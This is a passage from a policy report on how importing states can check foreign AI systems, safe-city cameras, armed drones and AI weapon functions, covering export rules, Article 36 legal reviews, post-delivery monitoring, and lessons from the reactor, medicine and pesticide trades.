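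The most troubling case in the survey is from Rwanda, where supporters of the government used language models to mass-produce social media messages that imitated popular support. The models worked as their users intended, and if a model is hosted, the supplier may be the only outsider able to notice such use, because it can see thousands of similar requests coming from a few accounts. If propagandists download an open-weight model and run it themselves, the supplier cannot see their requests.

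Few failures of imported language models in government are well documented. This may be because the systems are new and their failures have yet to come to light, or because most of the systems are adequate for what officials ask of them. Outsiders cannot yet tell which is true of El Salvador's health app. The withdrawal of Fable 5 is better documented, but the model's answers were not the problem.

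### Whether the cameras reduced crime

Suppliers claim large benefits for safe city systems. In Nairobi, Huawei and the Kenyan phone company Safaricom installed more than 1,800 cameras, which send live pictures to a control centre at police headquarters. A Huawei executive told the Africa-China Reporting Project that the police could watch the whole city centre and dispatch officers quickly. Huawei also claimed that crime fell by 46% in 2015 in the areas of Kenya its systems covered.

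*Watching Huawei's “Safe Cities”*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared Huawei's claim that crime had fallen with Kenyan police statistics. Huawei installed its equipment in Nairobi and Mombasa in 2014. The following year, reported crime fell in Nairobi by less than Huawei said, and rose slightly in Mombasa. By 2017, Nairobi had more reported crime than before the installation.

This comparison casts doubt on the 46%, but it does not show that the cameras were useless. Huawei may have counted only the streets with cameras, whereas the police figures cover whole cities. People may also report more crimes when they have an emergency number that works, and crime in Nairobi might have risen even faster without the system. A fair test would compare streets with cameras to similar streets without them over the same years, using a victim survey as well as police reports.

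Researchers have tested ordinary cameras this way, mostly in rich countries. A 2019 review by the criminologists Welsh, Piza, Thomas and Farrington, covering 40 years of studies, found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras relative to areas without, with the largest reductions in car parks. It would therefore be surprising if working cameras in Nairobi had no effect on crime or had cut it by nearly half.

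The IDS study found no compelling evidence of less crime or terrorism in any of the 11 countries it covered. This is a weaker finding than evidence that crime stayed the same, because hardly anyone seems to have run a fair test in those countries. But it does put the burden of proof on the sellers. A supplier that advertises a 46% reduction could let the buyer's statisticians measure it and make part of the payment depend on the result.

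### Ignorance and intent

A buyer's ignorance explains some of these cases much better than others. In the table, inspection means a check by the buyer state itself.

| Case | What went wrong | Strength of the evidence | Could inspection have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, police network | Idle for years, then wrecked | Strong; corruption unproven | Yes, by costing the upkeep before signing |
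| Mauritius, cameras | Late, and closed to auditors | Strong, from the audit office | Partly; the police agreed to the secrecy |
| Papua New Guinea, data centre | Obsolete security | Fairly strong, from a rival's review | Yes, at delivery |
| Lahore, cameras | Unexpected Wi-Fi cards | Strong that they existed, none of misuse | The buyer removed them |
| Uganda and Zambia, phones | Spying on opponents | Moderate; Huawei denies it | No, the buyer wanted it |
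| Jordan, cash aid | Poor families rejected | Good on how, none on how often | Yes, by visiting a sample of families |
| Rwanda, language models | Fake popular support | One survey's account | No, the users wanted it |

Better inspection can make matters worse when a government means to do harm. Suppose a police force watches a crowd of 10,000 that includes 50 dissidents it wants to find. Software that wrongly flags 1% of the others puts about 100 innocent people under suspicion. An inspector who cuts that rate to 0.1% spares about 90 of them, but the police can now follow up nearly every alert and will find the dissidents sooner. In the worked example's terms, inspection raises q, but the dissidents need a higher w. They would be better off with judges who can refuse to authorise the surveillance, or with a supplier that refuses the sale.

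Intent is also difficult to infer from the outside. The IDS researchers found that Mozambique's cameras were in places where the political opposition is concentrated. This may be targeting, but in many countries opposition voters live in cities, where there is also more traffic and street crime. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing neighbourhoods of the same city with similar crime rates to see whether those that voted for the opposition got more cameras. The evidence from Uganda and Zimbabwe is more direct because it concerns what officials did with the pictures. Wakabi says the authorities there identified and monitored protesters even after the protests had ended.

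The secrecy clauses that shut out Mauritius's auditors could have hidden an embarrassing price, a breach of privacy or nothing of interest. In February 2025 the newly elected prime minister, Navinchandra Ramgoolam, told parliament that he had halted a mass surveillance system, apparently separate from the street cameras, that the previous government had allegedly run. International IDEA's *Mauritius* (2025) reports that the police and foreign cybersecurity experts were investigating after recordings of politicians' and journalists' phone calls were leaked. The system came to light after voters replaced the people who had reason to hide it, a change that technical inspectors could not have brought about.

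### How cases come to light

These cases cannot show how often imported systems fail. Journalists and campaigners look for scandals and rarely report on software that works. Failures are also more likely to become public in open countries. Suppose an open country and a closed one each have 20 imported systems. If 4 fail in the open country and 2 of those become public, while 12 fail in the closed country and only 1 becomes public, the open country appears to have twice as many failures when it has a third as many. Mauritius may look bad for this reason, because its audit office publishes its complaints.

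Some faults are also easier to detect than others. A dead camera is visible from the street, and an unpaid contractor will complain, but a false match leaves no trace unless the person concerned can prove the mistake and find a court that will listen. None of the camera cases includes a measured error rate for face recognition, the part that involves AI. The software may have worked well, but it is more likely that nobody measured its errors.

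*Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries*, an evidence review in the IDS repository, points out that the number of countries that have bought surveillance systems does not show how they use them. AidData's loan records would be a better starting point than sales figures, because they include loans whether or not the projects later caused a scandal. Researchers could take every safe city loan in the database, look for each project's audit report and acceptance test, and count how many systems were working five years after delivery. They would need a separate list for systems that governments bought without a Chinese loan, such as Uganda's.

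### Buyers who bargained

Kenya's dispute with Microsoft is the best-known recent case of a government not accepting a supplier's terms. In May 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42 announced a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya. The companies asked the government to commit to paying for a certain amount of computing capacity every year. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that talks broke down when the government could not guarantee as much as Microsoft wanted.

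President William Ruto gave another reason. NDTV's *Microsoft's $1 Billion Kenya Data Centre Project Halts Over Payment* quotes him as saying that Kenya would have to "switch off half the country" to power the centre. The first phase was to use about 100 megawatts and the whole project eventually 1 gigawatt. Kenya's peak demand is roughly 2.4 gigawatts, so the remark fits the full project, but the first phase would have used only about 4% of that demand. Power may therefore have been an easier reason to give in public than a lack of money.

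John Tanui, a senior official, said the data centre project had not failed and talks were continuing, Reuters reported in *Microsoft’s African data center falters on payment demands, Bloomberg News reports*. In September, Microsoft put Angela Nganga, whose background is in government relations, in charge of its East African business. Whitehead (2026), in *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*, still called the data centre the company's most stalled project in Africa.

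The guarantee would have affected inspection, although the dispute was not about safety. A government that must pay for a fixed amount of capacity each year cannot punish a bad supplier by taking that business elsewhere. In the worked example, this would reduce what a cheating seller could lose from 30 to 13, so Kenya would have to inspect more than twice as well to keep the seller honest. Kenya kept some of its bargaining power by not giving the guarantee, whatever its reason.

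Microsoft apparently kept its demand even though Chinese technology companies were expanding in Africa at the time, which could have made it fear losing Kenya to one of them. But the demand protected Microsoft's own revenue, so the case doesn't show whether the company would hold out as long for a condition that protected Kenyans.

Other governments can still bargain easily. In June 2026 Zambia signed a memorandum with Huawei on AI infrastructure for its 25 ministries and a jointly financed national data centre, according to Biometric Update's *Zambia deepens digital sovereignty push with Huawei AI partnership*. The plan includes digital training for about 5,000 young people over three years. Officials present the plan as a way to keep critical data in the country.

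Douala, Cameroon's largest city, signed a memorandum with Huawei on 28 April 2026. Cameroon Concord News' *Douala partners Huawei to advance digital transformation plans* reports that the memorandum covers video surveillance, traffic management, 200,000 land records and training for the city's engineers, and that the parties have not disclosed a price or contractual terms. The city council can still ask for the annual cost of maintenance over the equipment's life and insist that state auditors be exempt from any confidentiality clause. Mauritius's police could have made both requests in 2017, before signing a 20-year contract.

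## Military transfers: armed drones and weapons with AI functions

Armies, much like police forces, buy under secret contracts and neglect maintenance. But the arms trade also provides evidence, missing for cameras and chatbots, of what happens when a supplier restricts its exports. The United States had a published rule against exporting large drones. Rival suppliers won customers it had refused, and it then loosened the rule. Officials cited those rivals as a reason.

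People fly most of these drones by remote control, so the drone trade is better evidence about suppliers than about AI. But AI functions are spreading fast. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) reports that armed forces now routinely use AI-assisted targeting, autonomous weapons and drone swarms.

### The American rule on large drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement that the United States and six other countries founded in 1987. It aims to stop the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), a drone that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km is in Category I, and the regime's 35 members should approach any request for one with a "strong presumption to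 deny" it. They have more freedom with Category II, which includes other drones with a range of 300 km.

The threshold makes sense for a missile, but it also covered the Reaper, the main American armed drone, which returns to base after a mission. The Congressional Research Service lists only four countries to which the United States has exported Category I drones, all of them MTCR members: France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom.

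The United States turned down Jordan's request for armed drones and offered the United Arab Emirates (UAE) only an unarmed model, and both countries then bought armed drones from China. China is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), though it agreed in 1992 to follow its guidelines. The political scientists Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann tracked 18 countries that acquired armed drones between 2011 and 2019, and 11 of them bought from China (DroneXL, 2020). After China entered the market, non-democracies were four times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones.

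From 2017 the United States proposed that the MTCR relax its rule for some drones. The members did not agree, and in July 2020 the United States reinterpreted the rule on its own. It would treat selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km/h, a limit well above a Reaper's top speed, as Category II. The government said it hoped all the other members would adopt the new standard, according to Janes. According to Air Force Times' *How Washington’s drone policy is catching up to reality*, the Biden administration kept the policy and announced a more flexible reading of Category I in 2025. In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and began to review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft.

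Explaining the last change, an official told Reuters anonymously that it would make the United States the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China", as quoted in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. The 2020 change followed years of lobbying by American manufacturers, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*.

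### Whether rivalry explains the change

The sales data fit the official explanation fairly well. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has compiled data on military drone transfers since 1995. By 2023 it had counted 47 transfers of armed drones from Turkey, 34 from China, 12 from the United States and 8 from Iran, JNS reports. Chinese sales peaked in 2014, and Turkey was the largest supplier by 2021, according to UAS Vision's *CNAS Releases Open Source Dataset on Drone Proliferation*. The United States began to press for looser rules three years after the Chinese peak and loosened them again when Turkey was well ahead. Administrations of both parties moved in the same direction, so a change of president is a weak explanation for the shift.

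The September decision had other motives too. Saudi Arabia had asked for more than 100 Reaper-type drones in spring 2025, and the decision opened the way for that sale, which could form part of a $142 billion arms deal, according to The Jerusalem Post. A government might bend a rule for such a large customer even without a rival supplier. Some officials also thought that a rule written for missiles was a poor fit for reusable aircraft.

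American firms also lost fewer orders to the rule than its critics implied. Turkey's best-selling drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries about 150 kg, far below the Category I threshold, and Turkey is a member of the MTCR. A TB2 costs roughly $5 million and a Reaper about six times as much. Crisis Group's *Türkiye’s Growing Drone Exports* (2023) found that the TB2 generally costs less or performs better than its rivals. Most of the African governments that bought TB2s could not have afforded Reapers even if the rule had allowed the sales.

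The 2020 change did not lead to a surge in American sales either. The Trump administration approved 18 Reapers for the UAE that November, in a package worth about $23 billion. A year later the UAE suspended the talks, citing, among other things, restrictions on how it could operate the aircraft. The United States evidently kept some conditions it cared about even though the UAE could buy from China and already had.

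Rivalry thus explains much of this change, which is the clearest case in the AI and drone trade of a supplier state loosening a rule because of it. But the MTCR was never meant to protect people from drone attacks. The American policy on conventional arms transfers comes closer to doing so. In 2023 President Biden barred transfers when it was more likely than not that the buyer would use the weapons for atrocities or other serious violations of the laws of war. In April 2025 President Trump restored a 2018 policy that bars transfers only if the government knows in advance that the weapons will be used this way. Trump's order aimed to speed up arms sales and strengthen American industry, so competition may have contributed to this change as well, though the evidence is weaker.

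### Strikes and civilian deaths

Imports rose most sharply in Africa. CNAS (2024) counted roughly two transfers of military drones a year to the continent from 1995 to 2019 and nearly 13 a year from January 2020 to September 2023. Several importing governments copied Western strikes on insurgents and caused significant civilian casualties, according to *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) by the campaign group Drone Wars UK. The group later counted at least 943 civilians killed in 50 incidents in Africa over three years, more than half of them in Ethiopia.

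These deaths came before the United States loosened its export policy in September 2025 and mostly involved drones from other suppliers, so the change did not cause them. American refusals to sell armed drones had not kept them out of these wars. The count does not measure how many people would have died without drones. An army that lacks guided bombs may use artillery, which can kill more bystanders, but it may also leave distant towns alone because it cannot reach them.

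Ethiopia obtained armed drones from Turkey, China and Iran during its war with Tigrayan forces. On 7 January 2022 a drone dropped three bombs on a school compound in Dedebit that sheltered displaced people. Human Rights Watch found that the bombs killed at least 57 civilians. Investigators identified fragments of a guided bomb that the Turkish company Roketsan makes for the TB2 drone.

All three bombs hit the compound, so the drone probably went where its operator sent it. An acceptance test would have found nothing wrong. If the operator mistook the people in the school for fighters, better intelligence might have saved them. If the operator knew they were not fighters, only a refusal to sell or to fire could have saved them. American officials had raised humanitarian concerns with Turkey in the weeks before the strike. Turkish defence and aviation exports to Ethiopia had grown from about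 $235,000 in the first 11 months of 2020 to nearly $95 million in the same months of 2021. But the Ethiopian government, like Uganda's, had other suppliers.

### Drones that stopped working

Some buyers of Chinese drones got less than they expected. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that maintenance problems had left only one of Iraq's more than ten CH-4 drones fully fit for missions. Jordan put its six CH-4s up for sale the same year, only a few years after buying them, reportedly because it was dissatisfied with them.

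Both air forces and other customers could see that the aircraft were not flying. This may have contributed to the decline in Chinese sales, though these had peaked several years earlier. UAS Vision's reprint of the CNAS findings attributes Turkey's success to quick delivery and good publicity from the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. A supplier's reputation in this market depends on qualities that buyers can observe, such as whether a drone flies and destroys tanks. Buyers can much less easily see how often a drone contributes to an operator mistaking a bus for an army truck, and no supplier seems to have won or lost an order over such errors.

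### What AI adds to a weapon

Three functions matter most to an inspector. The first is target recognition, in which software compares a camera image with patterns it has learned and scores how closely an object resembles, say, a tank. It marks the object if the score is above a threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold, and if it is lower, the software finds more tanks but also marks more tractors by mistake.

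AI can also guide a drone without a radio link. When an enemy jams the signal, the drone can find its way by comparing the ground below with stored images, or keep following a target that the operator chose earlier. The drone is then harder to stop, but the operator can no longer call it off if a child walks into view.

A manufacturer can send a software update with a new recognition model after delivery. The update may fix a fault, add a type of target, or change how the weapon treats objects it previously handled correctly.

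Even without an update, the same software can perform very differently in a new place. Suppose it recognises 90% of military vehicles and wrongly marks 2% of civilian ones as military. The table compares a test range, where the seller uses equal numbers of each, with a road where nearly all the traffic is civilian.

| Place | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Correctly marked | Wrongly marked | Civilian share of marked vehicles |
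|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test range | 100 | 100 | 90 | 2 | 2% |
| Road | 10 | 990 | 9 | 20 | 69% |

The seller could truthfully report that 98% of the vehicles the software marked on the test range were military. On the road, an operator who trusted the software would attack about two civilian vehicles for every military one. A buyer needs to know the separate error rates for military and civilian vehicles and what traffic to expect, and the seller probably knows only the error rates.

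In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) describes four further difficulties. Developers cannot always explain why a system reaches its results, so a good test record may partly reflect luck. The training data may be biased or leave out conditions that the weapon will meet. Some systems keep learning in use and may develop new behaviour. An enemy can hack the software or change how an object looks, for example to make a school bus resemble a military transport.

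### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known report of an autonomous attack by an exported weapon is still disputed. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts described fighting in Libya a year earlier, when forces of the Turkish-backed Tripoli government pursued retreating opponents. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge into its target, among the weapons used and called it a lethal autonomous weapon with a "fire, forget and find" capability.

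Newspapers took this to mean that a drone had killed people autonomously for the first time, but the panel did not say so. Its report names no one killed by a Kargu-2 and does not show that the drone was in autonomous mode during the attack. The head of STM, the manufacturer, said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. However, STM had advertised the drone's on-board image processing and machine learning.

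An inspector with the mission logs and the installed software could probably settle the question, but the wreckage alone would not be enough because the same drone might fly in either mode. The transfer broke the UN arms embargo on Libya, so neither the seller nor the buyer had much reason to hand over records.

### Legal reviews of imported weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers first ask whether a treaty or custom bans this type of weapon. If not, they apply the general rules, such as the ban on weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. They can also approve a weapon on conditions. Buchan imagines an armed ground vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians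 well at low speed in good weather but much worse at high speed in bad weather. The reviewer could permit its use only at low speed in good weather.

A state importing a weapon must not rely on the seller's review. According to a 2006 guide by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the state must do its own review before it signs, and should first get all the relevant data from the seller. It can use the seller's test results but must reach its own conclusion. Buchan adds that sellers may exaggerate a weapon's accuracy, and that the buyer may intend to use it in ways the seller never considered.

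Few states seem to do this. Gilles Giacca told the ICRC's law and policy blog that between 15 and 20 of the protocol's 174 parties are known to carry out their own reviews, while many others rely on manufacturers or other states. His count is slightly high, because his examples include the United States, which conducts reviews but has not ratified the protocol. Governments usually keep reviews secret, so other states may also be conducting them. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the national procedures of nine countries: seven in Europe, plus New Zealand and the United States.

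The seller's review may not exist. Turkey, Israel and the United States are not parties to the protocol, so Article 36 does not bind them. Israel and the United States conduct reviews anyway, but according to Buchan the American ones cover only weapons and weapon systems. Buchan thinks that software that only suggests targets to an officer also needs a review, as a "means" of warfare. If an army imports such software from an American firm and relies on the United States to review it, the software may never have been reviewed.

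The duty covers only "new" weapons, so it is less clear when it applies to updates. The ICRC's online casebook counts an approved weapon as new if it is later modified. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change, while Australia intends to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. Buchan's test works well for hardware, since a lighter drone that burns less fuel plainly needs no new review. But a retrained recognition model may behave differently while looking the same to its buyer, who cannot tell whether the change is material without testing the model.

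A small test may be enough to catch an update that makes the software less accurate. Suppose an army keeps 500 pictures of civilian vehicles from its own region and runs the software on them after every update. If the software wrongly marked 1% of them before an update and 3% afterwards, rejecting any version that marks ten or more would catch the change 93% of the time. The same rule would wrongly reject an unchanged version about 3% of the time. The army also needs the right to run the software on its own pictures and to keep the old version until the new one passes.

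Reviews cover only the normal or expected use of a weapon and leave out deliberate misuse.

### Recent advice on buying military AI

Several institutes have recently shifted from studying how militaries use AI to studying how they buy it. For *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) examined public documents, held a workshop and interviewed officials and other experts. They conclude that a buyer should ask whether it needs AI at all, keep or oversee an independent capacity to test the supplier's claims, and make clear who is responsible for each decision. They also want governments to publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates and test procedures. A small state could copy a published list at almost no cost.

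Their three case studies show how strong the pressure for speed is:

- Ukraine lets military units choose from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products. These reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review, but few details of it are public.
- The United States set out in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months.
- Britain wants to deliver digital projects within three years and improve them in use. It is also piloting a shared platform that tests AI models for reliability and security.

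Goussac and Boulanin write that it is "difficult to establish" how far such governments keep their promises about responsible AI when they buy quickly. All three have far more engineers than a typical importer and buy much of their equipment at home. Ukraine can also identify a bad product within days because its soldiers are using it in battle. An army that adopts the same fast procedure in peacetime does not get that feedback.

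In *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Goussac and Rain Liivoja write that manufacturers may have extensive performance data that reviewers could use, but contracts and trade secrets can prevent them from sharing it. Buying AI is also more like buying a service than goods, because the supplier keeps changing it. An importer should therefore negotiate for data on later versions as well as the first.

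UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has consulted governments region by region. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) reflects on those consultations. NPSGlobal, an Argentine foundation, also argues that states need the practical capacity to know what they are acquiring. None of this work so far includes a public example of an importing state that tested an AI weapon and rejected it.

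### Monitoring after delivery

Supporters of looser American rules can argue that a customer who buys a Reaper instead of a Chinese drone at least accepts American supervision. The written rules provide for considerable supervision. The MTCR guidelines make the exporting government responsible for ensuring that a Category I drone is used only for its stated purpose. The United States forbids buyers to transfer American weapons without permission and requires them to consult with it regularly about how they use the largest drones. The State and Commerce departments both check on exports after delivery.

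The practice has been weaker. In 2022 the US Government Accountability Office examined military support to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which had been bombing Yemen since 2015. It found that the State Department could not show that it had investigated possible misuse of American equipment there. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported on the most sensitive weapons sent to Ukraine, which officials are supposed to count by serial number. The counts were overdue for about $1 billion worth, or 59% of the total. This does not mean that the weapons were stolen, and counting them in a war is hard. But if the United States has trouble locating the missiles it supplies, it is unlikely to know how they are used.

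China and Turkey seem to publish no comparable audits, so outsiders cannot say whether their monitoring is better or worse.

These checks mainly guard against theft and resale. A serial number identifies the drone but not the version of its software or the threshold that an officer chose for it. AI weapons could in principle be easier to monitor than older ones, because they can record the camera's images and how the software scored them. The supplier state could demand those logs after a disputed strike and withhold updates if the buyer refused. Many buyers would object that this gives a foreign government a view of their operations and a way to cripple their weapons. They could buy from a supplier that asked for less, so competition could easily erode this condition.

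### Declarations on human control

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described this as a rule that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The Chinese account was vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control.

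TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. The published accounts don't mention exports. As far as anyone can tell, a third country's army could use a Chinese or American weapon in autonomous mode without breaching the understanding. It would also be hard to call a single drone strike a major military operation, and a human was almost certainly at the controls over Dedebit.

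The understanding extends an earlier one between Xi and Joe Biden. In November 2024, they affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Exports were not an issue then because neither country sells nuclear weapons.

Broader declarations are losing support. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the declaration from the 2024 Seoul summit on responsible military AI, but only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit signed its successor, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. These declarations are not binding, but an importer could still copy their principles into its contracts, and a supplier whose own government had signed them would find it awkward to refuse.

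The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 requires its parties to assess whether a buyer might use the weapons for serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, and to refuse the sale if the risk is overriding. Of the four largest suppliers in the CNAS count, only China is a party. Turkey and the United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Iran did not sign.

The treaty also covers weapons, not the AI models inside them. According to a SIPRI paper by Kolja Brockmann, national export controls usually cover software specially designed or modified for a listed weapon, but exempt publicly available software. Governments have not agreed on which military uses of AI call for stricter control. An army could therefore download an open-weight recognition model, train it on pictures of enemy vehicles and install it on cheap commercial drones. No supplier state would have reviewed the resulting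 weapon, and Article 36 would leave that review to the army's own government.

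## Comparable trades: reactors, medicines and pesticides

Governments also depend on foreign suppliers for nuclear reactors, medicines and pesticides, and few importers can check these products thoroughly themselves. Each trade has tried a different remedy. Countries that sell reactors agreed on common conditions of sale. Many medicine regulators rely on inspections by the World Health Organization (WHO). Countries that ban a pesticide but still export it must warn the importer. The oldest of these remedies dates from the 1970s, so there is evidence of how well they work.

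### Reactors

In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil nuclear reactors, along with technology for enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel. Both processes are used for nuclear power and for nuclear weapons. Gall (1976) wrote that this would be the largest transfer of nuclear technology ever to a developing country and could start a commercial rivalry that helped weapons spread.

Brazil had bought its first power reactor from an American company. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States changed its policy on supplying reactor fuel, and Brazil came to see it as an unreliable supplier, according to the Wilson Center, an American research institute. West Germany badly wanted to sell Brazil reactors. *From Bonn with Love*, a study of West Germany's motives, lists helping the nuclear industry among the country's three main interests. Brazil could therefore ask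 for more, and West German officials told American diplomats that Brazil would not buy the reactors unless the deal included enrichment and reprocessing, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 5604 From the Embassy in the Federal Republic of Germany*.

The United States proposed delaying all such deals until the suppliers had discussed common policies. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy* records the West German reply of 21 March that these were the best terms Brazil would accept and that the suppliers were unlikely to agree. West Germany and Brazil signed the deal three months later. American officials also pressed West Germany to leave out centrifuges, the most efficient enrichment technology, and the final deal relied on a less proven method. Competition still gave Brazil technology that the United States did not want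 it to have.

The deal made the United States more anxious to form what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. To bring in France, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus, according to documents published by the Wilson Center. That promise led to weak rules. The first guidelines, from autumn 1975, called for "restraint" in selling sensitive technology. France opposed making every buyer open all its nuclear facilities to international inspectors, and the group adopted that condition only in 1992. Stewart (2025) argues in *Finally a functional regime* that the group was incomplete until the 1990s.

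Nuclear suppliers became more careful in the late 1970s. France and West Germany both announced that they would stop exporting reprocessing plants, and France withdrew from a contract to build one in Pakistan. Sarkar (2018) argues in *Whack-A-Mole* that American pressure on Western Europe in those years only partly succeeded. Buyers also found ways around the restrictions, as Brazil's navy did by developing its own centrifuges. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from full inspections, and American, French and Russian firms hoped to sell reactors there.

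These conditions were meant to stop the spread of weapons, so buyers had to find another way to check that their reactors were safe. Some relied on the seller's regulator. In the 1970s, the Philippines ordered an American reactor for a region with earthquakes and volcanoes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the export in 1980 without assessing the danger to people near the site, and an American court upheld this approach. The plant never operated, but the Philippines kept paying for it until 2007.

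The United Arab Emirates hired its own inspectors. It set up a nuclear regulator in 2009, shortly before ordering four reactors from a South Korean group for about $20 billion. The regulator's first head was William Travers, a former senior official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and many of the early staff were also experienced foreigners. South Korea was already building reactors of the same design, so the new regulator could start from the Korean safety review and concentrate on differences such as warmer seawater. It still took almost five years to decide on the first operating licence, which it granted in 2020.

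That caution was reasonable. In 2013 South Korean investigators found that suppliers had forged test results for safety cables, and the operator had to replace cables at the plant that served as the model for the Emirati reactors. A buyer that had accepted the Korean approval would have depended on the Koreans to discover the forgery.

An AI buyer can copy only part of the UAE's approach. A single reactor design may run for sixty years, which gives inspectors time to learn it, and they have few suppliers to watch. Uranium is also scarce enough for them to count. If the UAE spent 1% of its reactor order on inspection, it would have $200 million. For El Salvador, 1% of its health loan is $750,000, which is too little to fund a permanent regulator but plenty to test a single app.

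### Medicines

Malaria patients cannot tell a good tablet from a bad one by looking. *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* (Bassat, Tanner and colleagues, 2016) cites a review of 251 studies in which 30% of 9,348 antimalarial samples failed chemical or packaging tests. The samples were not representative of all antimalarials, and 63 of the 104 countries with malaria had no public reports on antimalarial quality. Two of the paper's five authors worked for Novartis, which sells antimalarials.

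These failures are poor evidence about competition, because they include fakes, manufacturing mistakes and tablets that spoiled in storage. Price seems to matter in one case. The recommended combination treatments cost about twice as much as a single drug, but malaria parasites are more likely to become resistant to a drug taken alone. Surveys from 2010 to 2013 still found the single drug on sale in Africa and Southeast Asia, which Bassat and colleagues attribute partly to its price. Patients who buy it save money, but much of the harm falls on people who later catch resistant malaria.

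WHO's remedy is prequalification. A manufacturer submits its data, and WHO's experts review the data and inspect the factory and any contractor that ran the trials. If the product passes, WHO adds it to a public list. Large international buyers use the list in their tenders, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to apply, and they must meet the standard before they can compete on price.

In a 2008 survey, 3 of 83 prequalified medicines failed quality tests, compared with 29 of 48 that were not prequalified. Careful manufacturers are probably more likely to apply for prequalification, which would explain part of the difference. This hardly matters to a ministry choosing a supplier, because the list identifies the better products either way.

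The national regulator still has to approve each medicine. Under WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines*, it gets confidential access to the assessment, inspection and test results, and promises a decision within 90 days. It does not have to inspect the factory again, but it can refuse the product. Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification* puts the median time to registration at 90 days, compared with about two years by the ordinary route. WHO also relies on other regulators' inspections, and when a strong regulator has already approved a product, prequalification takes an average of 6 months instead of 17, according to GHTC's *New report credits WHO with reforms that accelerate access to health innovations*.

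The procedure covers only a small part of the market. *The World Health Organization Prequalification Program and Clinical Pharmacology in 2030* reports 403 rapid registrations from 2013 to 2018 in 36 countries and a group of Caribbean states, or about 11 per country. Uganda alone had 3,130 medicines on its register in 2012, 96% of them imported, according to *Registration and local production of essential medicines in Uganda*.

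Relying on another body's inspections can also help a regulator learn to do its own. *Efficient regulatory approval of two novel HIV prevention interventions* describes how Zimbabwean officials took part in WHO's reviews and factory inspections. However, Health Policy Watch reports complaints about inconsistent reviews, excessive demands for data and staff shortages at WHO's inspectorate. The inspectorate also gets about 30% of its funding from manufacturers' fees, so WHO depends partly on the firms it inspects.

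A laboratory can measure how much active ingredient a tablet contains and compare the result with an agreed limit, such as the 85–115% of the stated amount accepted in one survey in Tanzania. Diagnostic models have no agreed limit for errors, and a model's error rate may change with the patients' language, age or illnesses. WHO's factory inspectors could tell El Salvador a good deal about a tablet, but an AI inspectorate in Geneva would need Salvadoran cases to say much about DoctorSV.

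### Pesticides

The Rotterdam Convention, which has 167 parties, gives importing countries information about pesticides and other chemicals and a right to refuse them. A country that bans a pesticide but still exports it must notify the importing government. Chemicals on a shared list are also subject to prior informed consent, under which each party has nine months to say whether it will accept imports, accept them on conditions or refuse them. Exporting countries must make their firms comply with these decisions.

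Many governments do not say whether they will accept imports of the chemicals listed under the Rotterdam Convention. In June 2026 only 58 parties had answered for all 55 listed chemicals whose deadlines had passed, according to the secretariat's website (BRS Conventions, 2026). Of the other 109, 10 had never answered at all. In 2024 the convention's compliance committee was still helping one government name an official who could receive the notices.

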